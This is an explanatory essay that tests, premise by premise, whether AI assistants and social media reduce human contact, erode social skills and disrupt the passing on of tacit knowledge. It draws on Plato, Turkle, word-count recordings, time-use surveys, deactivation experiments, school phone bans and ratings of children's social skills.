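# Whether AI assistants and social media could erode human social skills and the passing on of knowledge

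## The argument and the terms it uses

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Social media are services on which people share messages, pictures and videos. Both take up time and supply help or amusement that people used to get mainly from each other. Critics fear that this will make people worse at dealing with one another, and that some of what older people know will die with them because nobody younger spent enough time with them to learn it.

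People who discuss this fear tend to conflate three claims: that people interact less, that they have become less skilled at it, and that knowledge is failing to reach the next generation. These claims need different evidence. For example, a time-use survey can show that people meet less often, but not that they have become less socially skilled.

Most people know AI through a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which they use mainly for tasks and information. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is an AI system that its makers designed, or its users treat, as a friend, partner or confidant. The two categories overlap, since someone who opens an assistant for homework help may end up telling it about a break-up.

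### The five premises

Few people who voice the worry set it out as an argument. Written out in steps, it needs five premises.

1. People learn social skills, and keep them up, by practising with other people.
2. AI assistants and social media displace some of that practice.
3. The loss of practice is large enough to lower people's skill.
4. Much knowledge passes on only through contact between people, and devices displace that contact too.
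5. The losses build up over generations instead of correcting themselves.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that people alive today are getting worse at dealing with one another. Premise 4 is a separate route to harm, because a family could lose its know-how even if all its members kept their social skills. Most of the alarm depends on premise 5, because without it the argument describes a temporary decline that parents and schools could reverse.

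People tend to skip premise 3. They observe that teenagers see less of each other, add that practice matters, and treat a decline in skill as proved. But someone who goes from four hours of conversation a day to three may lose no measurable skill. How much practice a skill needs is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a toddler and a forty-year-old.

### What the terms mean

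A social skill is a learned ability to deal with other people, such as taking turns in conversation, reading expressions or settling a quarrel. These skills depend on basic social capacity, the inborn readiness to learn language and respond to others, which a baby shows by turning towards a voice. The difference matters for premise 5 because people who lose only a skill still have the capacity to learn it again.

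Displacement happens when time with a device, or help from it, replaces contact between people. For example, a pupil who used to ask a classmate about the homework might now ask an assistant. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reviews classroom studies that found something similar, as children's questions shifted from classmates towards AI and quieter students asked their teachers even less. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) contrasts companion chatbots with telephones and messaging services, which connect people to each other. A companion chatbot can absorb someone's social attention without connecting them to another person, so friends and relatives lose the conversation as well.

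Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have given a person practice. One example is a driver who follows satellite navigation everywhere and can no longer cross town without it. Some writers use the word only for the decay of a skill the learner once had, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) does in discussing medical training. This kind of loss is easier to detect because earlier assessments showed that the person was competent. But the narrower definition leaves out the people this argument is mostly about. A fourteen-year-old who never learns to sit through an awkward silence has no earlier score, so researchers have to compare that teenager with other people or with earlier generations, which is much messier.

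Transmission is the passing of knowledge or skill from one generation to the next by teaching, imitation or shared work, as when a father shows his daughter how to bleed a radiator. Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and a stranger can follow from the text, such as a bus timetable. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people mostly learn beside someone who has it, such as how to tell from a toddler's cry whether the child is tired or hurt. Premise 4 is almost entirely about tacit knowledge, because people can pass on codified knowledge well without being together, and a chatbot is rather good at delivering it.

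### A family recipe

Suppose a teenager wants to cook the stew that their grandmother makes every New Year, and asks a chatbot instead of calling her. If the teenager gets on easily with people and has already spent years cooking with her, the family has lost only a phone call. Interaction has decreased, but social skills and the passing on of knowledge are intact.

Suppose instead that the teenager eats with the grandmother every Sunday, but uses a chatbot to word every apology and talk through every row with a cousin. The teenager has as much contact as before, but doesn't practise patching up a quarrel. Or suppose the teenager and the grandmother talk warmly for hours about everything except cooking. When she dies, nobody knows how the onions should smell before the meat goes in. Transmission has failed despite plenty of contact and no lack of social skill. It could also have succeeded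 with no contact at all, if she had left a good enough recipe.

*Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026) gathered the views of young people, parents and teachers in Saudi Arabia, and includes a seven-year-old who had asked an AI system how to make up with siblings. The study warns that such exchanges can replace family bonds and weaken the custom of turning to relatives for support. This testimony shows that some children ask AI systems for this kind of advice and that the practice causes concern, but it does not show whether their families now talk less.

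The assistant's design also makes a difference. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) asked DeepSeek V3.2 for a recipe, and by default it gave a long, complete answer. When they instructed it to make the user think, it began with questions, which is closer to what a grandmother would do. They present this as a toy example and did not test whether anyone learned more.

### Plato's complaint about writing

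The fear that a tool will weaken the people who use it is very old. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato's dialogue of about 370 BC, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth presented the invention of letters to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus disagreed. In the English translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he predicts that people who learn letters will grow forgetful because they will stop exercising their memory. Losing an ability through disuse is a form of what is now called deskilling.

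Thamus also objects that pupils will read many things "without instruction" and seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that written words cannot answer questions about their meaning, whereas a living teacher can, and also knows whom to address and when to keep quiet. The complaint about unanswered questions does not apply to chatbots, which answer them at any hour. If anything, this makes chatbots closer rivals to living teachers than books were.

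Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken memory. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), drawing on Walter Ong's 1982 book *Orality and Literacy*, describes how oral cultures, which could store knowledge only in memory, preserved it through set phrases, repetition and participation. Writing ended the need for that kind of memory. Yet hardly anyone thinks this was a bad trade, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) observes that literacy "is not generally thought to have diminished human cognition".

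Later tools have a mixed record. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, pooling 79 and 54 classroom studies, which both found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It also cites research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. So the history of false alarms is a reason for caution about the new alarm, but it can't settle whether the new alarm is justified. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, use that history to argue for caution about an economic model in which AI shrinks the stock of shared knowledge.

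The comparison with writing also leaves out a difference between memory and social skills. A notebook can store what people used to memorise, but it is much less clear what could store a person's ability to calm an angry neighbour, which is useful only if the person can do it on the spot.

### Turkle on conversation and phones

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the modern version of the complaint about conversation. She has studied people's relations with computers for five decades, and *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) ranks her among the foundational thinkers of digital life. She starts from premise 1, saying in Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024) that "face-to-face conversation is where intimacy and empathy develop."

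Her 2015 book *Reclaiming Conversation* argued that phones were wearing this away by leaving people only half present. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview about the book, she described a father who had talked to his first daughter throughout her baths but now did email on his phone during the next child's. She cited experiments in which even a silenced phone on the table lowered the quality of a conversation and the connection people felt. She also cited a 40 percent fall in measures of empathy among college students over twenty years, and a summer camp where children's empathy recovered after five days without phones.

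The last two items support her case less than they seem to. The twenty years to 2015 began in 1995, twelve years before the first iPhone, so smartphones cannot explain the whole fall. The camp result looks more like phones distracting people from using a skill they still have, since a skill that people have really lost does not usually come back in five days. That would be good news, and it would count against premise 3.

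Turkle uses stronger language now because of chatbots. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, her preface to the book's tenth-anniversary edition, she writes that what was a flight from conversation is becoming "the death of conversation itself", and she calls social media the "gateway drug". She argues that people learn to understand others through the effort of dealing with someone who disagrees or gets bored, and that a chatbot removes that effort. She told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, that people once talked to each other, then talked through machines, and "now we just talk to machines".

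She thinks lost time is only part of the mechanism. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she says in an interview with Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. By this account, a person could see friends as often as before and still become less willing to put up with them.

The publisher of Turkle's latest book, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), goes further and describes AI as "coming for our capacity for attachment". Taken literally, that is a claim about basic social capacity, and nothing in the phone evidence supports it. Turkle is more hopeful in her preface, where she writes that conversation "is something we can forget, but also something we can remember". So Turkle, the best-known advocate of premises 1 to 3, does not seem to accept premise 5.

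### Who presses the worry about AI now

Mazzone (2025), a project director at the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, states the argument bluntly in an essay on what AI will do to human traits by 2035: "Social skills and confidence are lost when they are not practiced regularly." Mazzone offers the pocket calculator and satellite navigation as precedents. The evidence above gives some support to the navigation example but points against the calculator example.

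Imagining the Digital Future's *Heart & Soul*, a chapter of essays by invited experts, contains many similar predictions. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher, expects AI to offer "on-demand help that outcompetes human help", which applies premise 2 to ordinary assistants as well as companions. Greg Sherwin, a technologist, thinks people will get their emotional intelligence more from chatbot exchanges than from experience. The sociologist Aneesh Aneesh comes closest to premise 5, arguing that kindness and politeness developed in families with long memories and heavy obligations, and that people get less of this training as more of them live alone. But Aneesh blames mostly modern institutions and says the decline began long before AI. The essays offer little data to support these forecasts.

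Some of the warnings now come from inside the industry. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers train AI systems to please users in the moment and pay too little attention to how months of use affect them. They write that an assistant that affirms everything and demands nothing back may give its users fewer chances to exercise core social skills. They also worry that people who ask a chatbot for dates and shared stories, instead of piecing them together in conversation, may change how a community passes on its memory. Their paper synthesizes other people's research, and it reports benefits too. For example, practicing a difficult conversation with an AI system can make someone more confident in the real one.

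Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, share Turkle's concern about expectations. They argue that relationships that need patience and disagreement become harder to sustain once conversation is always available and agreeable. They also extend premise 4 to the workplace, where chatbots take over the drafting and summarising through which beginners used to become experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) treats the same problem as an economic one.

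Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, argue that the AI safety field has overlooked the risk of deskilling. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found no work on it. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with any threat to users' cognition or mental health. The technical documents for seven major families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, also contain little about such threats. One reason Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest is that testers can find violent or false text by reading a model's output, which doesn't show the slow and partial loss of a user's skills.

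A keyword search of this kind will miss papers that use other words, and psychologists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere. The finding is fairly convincing, but only about the people who build AI. The studies of deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard go on to review concern critical thinking, essay writing, programming and medical examinations, not conversation. The closest work in the wider literature is on moral deskilling, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the idea that technology takes away occasions to practise moral judgement. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate that work. For social skills in particular, the claim that lost practice leads to lost ability is still largely an inference from other kinds of skill.

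### Three replies

Three counter-arguments come up again and again, and they aim at different premises.

- People want human company and will go on seeking it out whatever a chatbot offers, which attacks premise 2, that devices displace practice with people.
- Children and the sick need other people to look after them, and this attacks premise 3, because care would keep practice from falling far enough to lower skill, as well as the part of premise 4 that says devices displace the contact through which knowledge passes.
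- Oral and uncontacted communities live without these technologies and still raise capable children, which attacks premise 5, since skills that survive somewhere are skills that other people could learn again.

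## Whether AI assistants and social media reduce contact between people

Premise 2 is that devices displace practice with other people, either by taking up time or by removing the reason to ask for help. For example, someone who gets a tax answer from a chatbot no longer rings the uncle who knows about tax, and so misses the family news he would have shared.

Devices can also increase contact. If an assistant helps someone finish a report early, that person can spend the extra time with friends. All of these effects could occur in the same person in the same week, and one way to find out which is largest is to take the device away. If the device reduced contact mainly by taking up time, the heaviest users should gain the most company. If it reduced contact mainly by giving people fewer reasons to ask each other for help, they should start asking each other more. If it mainly freed time, people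 without it should work longer and see less of their friends.

### Fewer spoken words

The best evidence that people talk less is an accidental finding by the psychologists Valeria Pfeifer of the University of Missouri–Kansas City and Matthias Mehl of the University of Arizona. They were repeating a 2007 study of whether women talk more than men, in which people spoke an average of about 15,900 words a day. In recordings of about 2,200 new participants, Pfeifer found an average of about 12,700. Mehl assumed that she had made an error, but a second check gave the same figure.

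The recordings came from 22 studies conducted between 2005 and 2019. In *Sliding Into Silence?*, Pfeifer and Mehl (2026) compared the word counts with the year of each study and found that people spoke about 338 fewer words a day each year. Pfeifer puts the total fall at about 28 percent. In *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), Mehl gives rounder figures of about 16,000 words a day in 2005 and 12,700 in 2019, which would be a fall of about 21 percent.

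Both the old and the new counts come from the Electronically Activated Recorder, a small audio recorder that more recent studies run as a phone app. Several times an hour, from morning to night, it automatically records a short clip of whatever is audible. *Assessing language background and experiences among heritage bilinguals*, which used the same tool, notes that wearers can't tell when it is recording. Clips of 30 seconds may cover only about 2.5 percent of the day, according to *Conversational Time Travel*. Researchers count the words in the clips and scale up, so at that rate each recorded word represents about forty. The result is rough for any one person but fairly good as an average for a few hundred. People also don't have to remember how much they talked, which hardly anyone could do.

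The main weakness of this evidence is that the people who wore the recorders were not chosen to represent the public, and different kinds of people took part in different years. A study of recently divorced people living alone will probably pick up less talk than a study of couples, whatever the year. If the quieter groups happened to be studied later, part of the measured decline reflects who took part rather than a change in how much people talk. Because the year varies only from one study to the next, the strength of the evidence for a trend also depends more on the number of studies, 22, than on the number of people, 2,200. The samples were all Western, and mostly American. One advantage is that the studies dealt with other matters, such as coping with breast cancer, adjusting to divorce and the social effects of meditation, so participants could not have talked more or less to suit a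 theory about declining conversation.

The decline was steeper among people under 25, who spoke about 452 fewer words a day with each passing year, compared with 314 fewer for older people. That fits the idea that phones and social media played a part, since young people adopted them fastest. But the older group's decline was still substantial, and Mehl thinks the cause is broader. He points to the loss of small exchanges, such as asking a cashier for help or a stranger for directions. Self-checkouts and satellite navigation removed the need for many of these, independently of social media. Pfeifer says in UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?* that the study cannot directly determine the cause.

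Chatbots cannot have caused the decline in talking, because the last recordings date from 2019 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mehl would be surprised if the trend had reversed since 2019, but he has no data on this.

Some of the missing words have moved to text messages and workplace chat, and Mehl accepts that the total across all channels may even have risen. This complicates premise 2, because a teenager who texts a friend is still dealing with a person and has to judge what will amuse or offend. But texting leaves out tone of voice, facial expression and the need to reply at once. Pfeifer says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that people build less trust and rapport in typed conversations. The recordings are therefore evidence that people get less practice at speaking and listening, but not that they have less contact overall.

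### Time spent socialising

Each year the US government collects time diaries by asking several thousand people aged 15 and over to go through the previous day, activity by activity, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The latest results, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), show that Americans spent an average of 35 minutes a day socialising and communicating in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015. The share who did any of it on an average day fell from 38 to 30 percent.

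Dividing the minutes by the shares gives the time people spent socialising on days when they did so, which was roughly 108 minutes in 2015 and 117 in 2025. So people are getting together less often but, if anything, for slightly longer.

Thirty-five minutes is much less than the time people spend in company, because the diary records only the main activity, so talk over dinner counts as eating. The 2025 figures are also missing six weeks in October and November, when a government shutdown stopped the interviews. Neither problem is likely to have created a trend that goes back two decades.

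Over those two decades, time spent socialising fell most among young people. Pandey (2026) reports in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* that people aged 15 to 24 went from an hour a day to 35 minutes, while the average for everyone fell from 45 minutes to 35. Young people now socialise less than people aged 55 to 64, who spent about 40 minutes a day on it in 2025 according to another Bureau of Labor Statistics release, *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes*.

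Meanwhile, time spent on games and leisure computing, which includes social media, rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025. These figures are averages for the whole population, so they don't show that the people who gained screen time were the ones who spent less time with others. Pandey lists other possible reasons for the decline in time together, including remote work, bigger homes with bigger televisions, food delivery, and the closure of libraries, coffee shops and churches. The average American still watches 2.6 hours of television a day, far more than the time spent on games and leisure computing.

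The diaries do not yet show an extra fall in socialising due to AI. Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025) puts the share who socialised on an average day in 2024 at 30 percent, and the share was the same a year later. But a single year is weak evidence, and an effect that began in 2023 would be hard to distinguish from the long decline already under way.

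### Paying people to leave social media

Experiments are better at separating causes. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay regular users of a service to give it up for a while and compare them with similar users who keep it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. They also reported greater wellbeing and knew less about the news.

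This supports premise 2, but the researchers relied on people's own reports of how they spent their time. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They worked with Meta, which owns both services, and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone had the experience of leaving. More than a quarter of the participants also let the researchers track which apps they used on their phones, which is a better measure than self-reports.

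People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes a day less, but they spent about three-quarters of that time on other apps, so their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it 20 minutes a day less, and their total phone time hardly changed. Mood improved very slightly in both groups, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Allcott and colleagues think this came mostly from using different apps, not from time away from the phone.

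If people who give up Instagram spend the time on TikTok and YouTube instead, then Instagram was mainly taking time from other apps, not from their friends. That is a serious problem for the simple claim that social media reduces contact between people by taking up their time. People who gave up Facebook spent nine fewer minutes on phone apps, but they may have spent some of that time with friends and some watching television.

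The experiment may understate the effect. It took place in the autumn of 2020, when the pandemic had made it harder to meet anyone. Each participant also quit Facebook more or less on their own, and someone who gives it up while all their friends stay on it may have nobody to talk to. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ if many users left at the same time. Fewer than one percent of the people they invited completed the experiment, so the results also may not hold for users who would never agree to leave.

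### Bans that cover a whole age group or school

Australia has tried something closer to having a whole age group leave social media at once. Since 10 December 2025, services such as TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule began and about three months afterwards. The children reported no significant change in how often they spent time in person with friends or family, but they used messaging services and online games more often. One parent said their daughter had swapped phone numbers with her friends before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group instead.

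These results do not rule out an effect of social media on how often children meet, because most of the children had not stopped using them. The share with an account on at least one of the restricted services fell only from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share using social media at least daily fell from about 61 to about 58 percent, according to the regulator's video summary of *Early days, early insights*. Half of the children who still had an account said that the service had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The surveys also took place at different times of year, the first running into the summer holidays and the second in March and April. eSafety warns that this may explain a rise in homework, and it could also hide a change in time spent with friends. eSafety planned further surveys six, twelve and 24 months after the rule began, which should be more informative.

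School phone bans are a better test in one respect, because the pupils are already in the same building and only their phones keep them from talking to each other. Phones in Focus, an American research project, has collected more than 68,000 survey responses from teachers and other school staff. Many staff said that pupils talk to each other more where schools ban phones for the whole day, according to the Youth Policy Lab's *First-of-its-kind national educator survey reveals both promise and peril* (2026). One teacher wrote that the ban "makes the lunchroom louder", and another said that pupils "are learning to socialize again".

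The louder lunchroom is believable, and teachers would notice it. But the teachers chose whether to answer, and those who like the bans may have been more likely to do so. They also gave impressions rather than counts of conversations. The remark about learning to socialise again is about skill, and a busy lunchroom can't show that pupils' skills improved. The pupils may have started using skills they already had, as at the summer camp Turkle cites.

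Pupils still have other screens when phones are banned. Teachers in the survey estimated that a third of their pupils use school laptops for texting, social media and other personal purposes, whatever the phone policy. David Figlio, who led a study of phone bans in Florida, made a similar point to KQED about laptops and tablets.

A more rigorous study followed schools that make pupils lock their phones in pouches. The bans cut unauthorised phone use, but the Washington Post's *School cellphone bans don’t affect test scores or attendance, study finds* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the average effect on test scores was "consistently close to zero". Semafor's *Smartphone bans in school offer mixed results, study finds* (2026) reports that pupils' wellbeing dipped at first and then recovered. Test scores and wellbeing are poor measures of contact, since pupils could talk much more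 at lunch without their marks changing.

### Two weeks without AI

Most research on chatbots and social life has looked at people who use them for company, but one analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations found that only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more common uses, such as writing and looking things up, also affect how much people see each other.

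The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and ran the experiment between May and July 2026. Of the participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. As in the later Facebook experiment, the one-day break meant that both groups knew they were in a study of abstention. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers also checked each person's ChatGPT history, which includes conversations on a phone. Participants answered five longer surveys, as well as short daily questions about how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

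The table shows the difference between the two groups' changes from their starting points. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
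| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

These are small effects. A rise of 0.18 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile for in-person contact. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened significantly as the days went by, but the average difference over the fortnight was small enough to be due to chance, so their description of socialising time as having risen significantly needs qualifying.

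People who lost their assistant saw more people and reported about the same working hours. This counts against the idea that assistants mainly free up time to spend with other people. If they did, those who lost one should have worked longer and seen less of their friends. They may have got less done in their working hours, but even then the assistant would not have been giving them extra time with friends.

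The evidence that AI assistants do harm by taking up people's time is mixed. If they did, the people who use them most each day should benefit most from a break. In Zhao and colleagues' study, daily use of ChatGPT made no difference to how much loneliness fell during a break, but loneliness fell more among people who had had an account for longer. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so going without it changes more of what they do. That would fit a gradual loss of the habit of asking other people.

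But few participants described such a loss. At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, and used a language model to sort the answers by theme. Only 7.7 percent mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. More of them, 18.8 percent, said they had sought more interaction in general, while 9.2 percent mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions and 8.5 percent felt more present in conversation. The 7.7 percent is probably an underestimate, since the question was not specifically about asking for help, but it is still weak evidence for an explanation that Zhao and colleagues feature in their summary of the findings.

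Experiences also varied. In their answers, 41.5 percent described better social interactions, 42.3 percent noticed little or no change, and 8.8 percent said things had become worse or gave a mixed account. An average effect of this size could come from everyone seeing slightly more people or from a large change in the lives of a few.

### How far to trust the experiment

The participants were paid volunteers from an online research panel, and all had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. People who can't do their jobs without an assistant would have refused, and AI may have changed their habits the most. Everyone knew how long they had to abstain, and nearly all the outcomes were self-reported. People who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks, with an $80 bonus for managing it, may have been inclined to notice the benefits. The control group's one-day break reduces this problem but doesn't remove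 it, because people who abstained for a day had much less to feel good about.

The study was also small for the effects it found. Zhao and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, but the significant effects on loneliness and social life are all smaller than that. A study of this size tends to exaggerate the small effects it detects. However, about 19 percent of those who completed the two-week condition broke the rules at some point, which would normally make the measured effect too small. OpenAI's grant programme helped pay the participants, but this seems unlikely to have biased the results, which are unwelcome to a company that sells AI assistants.

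Dropout is a bigger worry. After two weeks, 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the one-day group had left. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the break from AI would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the difference in dropout and got similar estimates, but no adjustment can correct for reasons for leaving that the researchers didn't measure.

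Two weeks later, only 442 of the original 625 participants answered a follow-up survey. Among them, the two-week group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 SD. The gap was larger than during the break itself, which is odd because the two-week group could use AI again. They said they were using it less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 of the respondents shared showed no significant difference. The follow-up did not measure in-person contact, so it can't show whether the two-week group was still seeing more people. Perhaps two weeks was long enough to revive a few friendships, but with so many people missing from the follow-up, it would be unwise to rely on that.

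Even with these weaknesses, this randomised experiment is the best evidence so far that general-purpose assistants displace some contact between people. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and the increase in contact appears in both the longer surveys and the daily reports. The 2020 election study of Facebook and Instagram was far larger and tracked many participants' phones, but the tracking recorded how they spent their screen time, not whom they met. In both studies, each person gave up the technology while most of their friends kept it. If a whole office lost its assistants at once, people would have more questions for each other, and the effect on contact might well be larger.

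Zhao and colleagues asked how many people the participants dealt with, how long they socialised and how they felt about it, but did not test how well they listened, read a face or handled a disagreement. The experiment is therefore not evidence that anyone's social skills had declined. If anything, these adults were dealing with more people within days of losing the chatbot, which suggests that they still had the skills they needed. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to test the skills themselves over years instead of weeks, preferably in people young enough to still be learning them.

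## Whether social skills have declined

Adults have rated American children's social skills on standard questionnaires since the 1980s, and since 2009 Australian teachers have rated nearly every child who starts school. Researchers can use these ratings to check premise 3, that the loss of practice is large enough to lower people's skill. Premise 1, that people learn social skills by practising with other people, is harder to test, because researchers would have to change how much practice children get and measure the effect on their skills.

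### How researchers measure social skill

Researchers usually measure a child's social skills by asking a teacher or parent questions, such as how well the child makes and keeps friends, and turning the answers into a score. These adults have watched the child for months in real situations, which researchers can't do in a laboratory. But the score also depends on what the adult thinks is normal.

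A performance test has right answers, so researchers could give the same test to groups of children thirty years apart and compare how many mistakes they make. In the test that Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues (2014) used in *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills*, children see 48 photographs of faces for two seconds each and write down whether the person is happy, sad, angry or afraid. But naming an emotion in a photograph is a small part of getting on with people, and a child could score perfectly without knowing how to join a game.

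Researchers can also ask people to rate themselves. This is inexpensive and may be the only way to learn what someone feels around others, but people who constantly interrupt often don't realize they do it.

Ratings are a weak way to compare children decades apart, because raters' standards can change along with the children. Suppose that each year's five-year-olds were slightly worse at sharing than the previous year's. A teacher rating how well a boy shares would compare him with his classmates and other recent pupils, so the average rating might hardly change. Changing standards can also make skills seem to decline when they haven't. If teachers learn to look out for social difficulties, they will report more of them even if the children are no different from before.

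One partial remedy is to compare children rated by similar adults at the same time, such as heavy and light screen users in the same school year. The large studies of change over time described below all rely on ratings, so drift could have affected them all.

### Ratings of American children from 1988 to 2016

The best-known test of whether technology has damaged children's social skills found no decline. *Kids These Days* (Downey and Gibbs, 2020) compared two nationally representative groups of American children. According to UC San Diego Health's *All That Social Media Hasn't Hurt Kids' Social Skills, Study Finds*, more than 19,000 started kindergarten in 1998, six years before Facebook, and more than 13,000 started in 2010, the year of the first iPad. Teachers and parents rated how the children dealt with others between kindergarten and fifth grade, when they were about eleven.

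The adults did not rate the later group as less skilled, even after Downey and Gibbs accounted for family characteristics and screen time. In almost every comparison, Downey said, "either social skills stayed the same or actually went up modestly".

This result counts against premise 3, because children had probably lost some practice by then. Uhls and colleagues cite a study in which the time American children spent playing away from screens fell by 20 percent between 1997 and 2003. Some of that play would have been solitary, so the loss of practice with other children may have been smaller. Still, if a loss of about that size did lower children's social skills, neither teachers nor parents noticed.

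Teachers may have missed a decline in social skills because their standards had slipped. But Downey and Gibbs also compared children within each group, where a change in standards matters much less, and found that those with heavy screen exposure developed socially in much the same way as those with little.

The exception was children who went on online games or social networks many times a day, whose social skills were lower. Perhaps only very heavy use displaces enough face-to-face practice to matter. It is just as plausible that children who struggle to socialize in person prefer to play online, and this kind of comparison can't show which came first.

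The younger group finished fifth grade in 2016, before most of them would have used social media much and long before ChatGPT was released. The study is therefore good evidence about television, computers and early tablets in primary school, but it has little bearing on teenagers, whose time with friends has fallen most.

*Kids these days and kids those days* (Frye, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) did include teenagers but covered an earlier period. It compared ratings of American schoolchildren from 1988 and 2007, given by parents, teachers and the pupils themselves. The publisher had replaced the questionnaire in between, so Frye and colleagues had to convert scores from one edition to the other.

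They did this by linear linking, which matches scores that lie equally far from the average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a group averages 50 on the old edition, with an SD of 10, and 100 on the new one, with an SD of 15. The conversion is then:

new score = 100 + (15 ÷ 10) × (old score − 50)

An old score of 60, one standard deviation above average, becomes 115. The conversion was based on fairly small groups of 240 parents, 221 teachers and 224 pupils, and any error in it would affect the whole comparison.

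Ratings were generally higher in 2007 than in 1988, although the pattern varied with the child's sex and grade and with who did the rating. Home computers, video games and the early internet spread during those years, so the ratings don't support the claim that these technologies ruined children's manners. But the first iPhone came out in 2007, so even if the children really had improved, smartphones could have reversed the improvement later.

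### Australia's record figure in 2024

More recent evidence is less comforting. Every three years, Australian teachers answer about 100 questions on each child in the first year of school for the Australian Early Development Census (AEDC). The questions cover five areas of development, including social competence. In 2024, 16,723 teachers rated 288,483 children, according to AEDC (2025). Mitchell Institute's *The Australian Early Development Census 2024* (2025) puts participation at 94.6 percent of children, so the census largely avoids bias from who chooses to take part.

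A child counts as "developmentally vulnerable" in an area of the Australian Early Development Census if their score falls below a fixed line. Researchers set the line in 2009 so that roughly the lowest tenth of scores fell below it, and they have kept it there, so later children can be compared with those of 2009. The table gives the share of children below the line for social competence, as reported in the Victorian Government's *Victorian trends from the Australian Early Development Census* (2025).

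| Year | Australia (%) | State of Victoria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| 2012 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| 2015 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| 2018 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 2021 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 2024 | 10.7 | 10.6 |

The national share of children who were vulnerable in social competence in 2024 was the highest since the census began. Compared with the 2021 rate, about one more child in every ninety was vulnerable. If scores followed a bell curve and every child's score fell by the same amount, the fall since 2021 would be about 0.06 standard deviations, which is very small. The fall was probably uneven, though. In the poorest fifth of areas, more than 16 percent of children were vulnerable.

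In the earlier censuses, from 2009 to 2021, the national figure stayed between 9.3 and 9.9 percent while smartphones and tablets spread through Australian homes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that screens were steadily weakening young children's social skills, unless teachers' standards were slipping at about the same rate as those skills.

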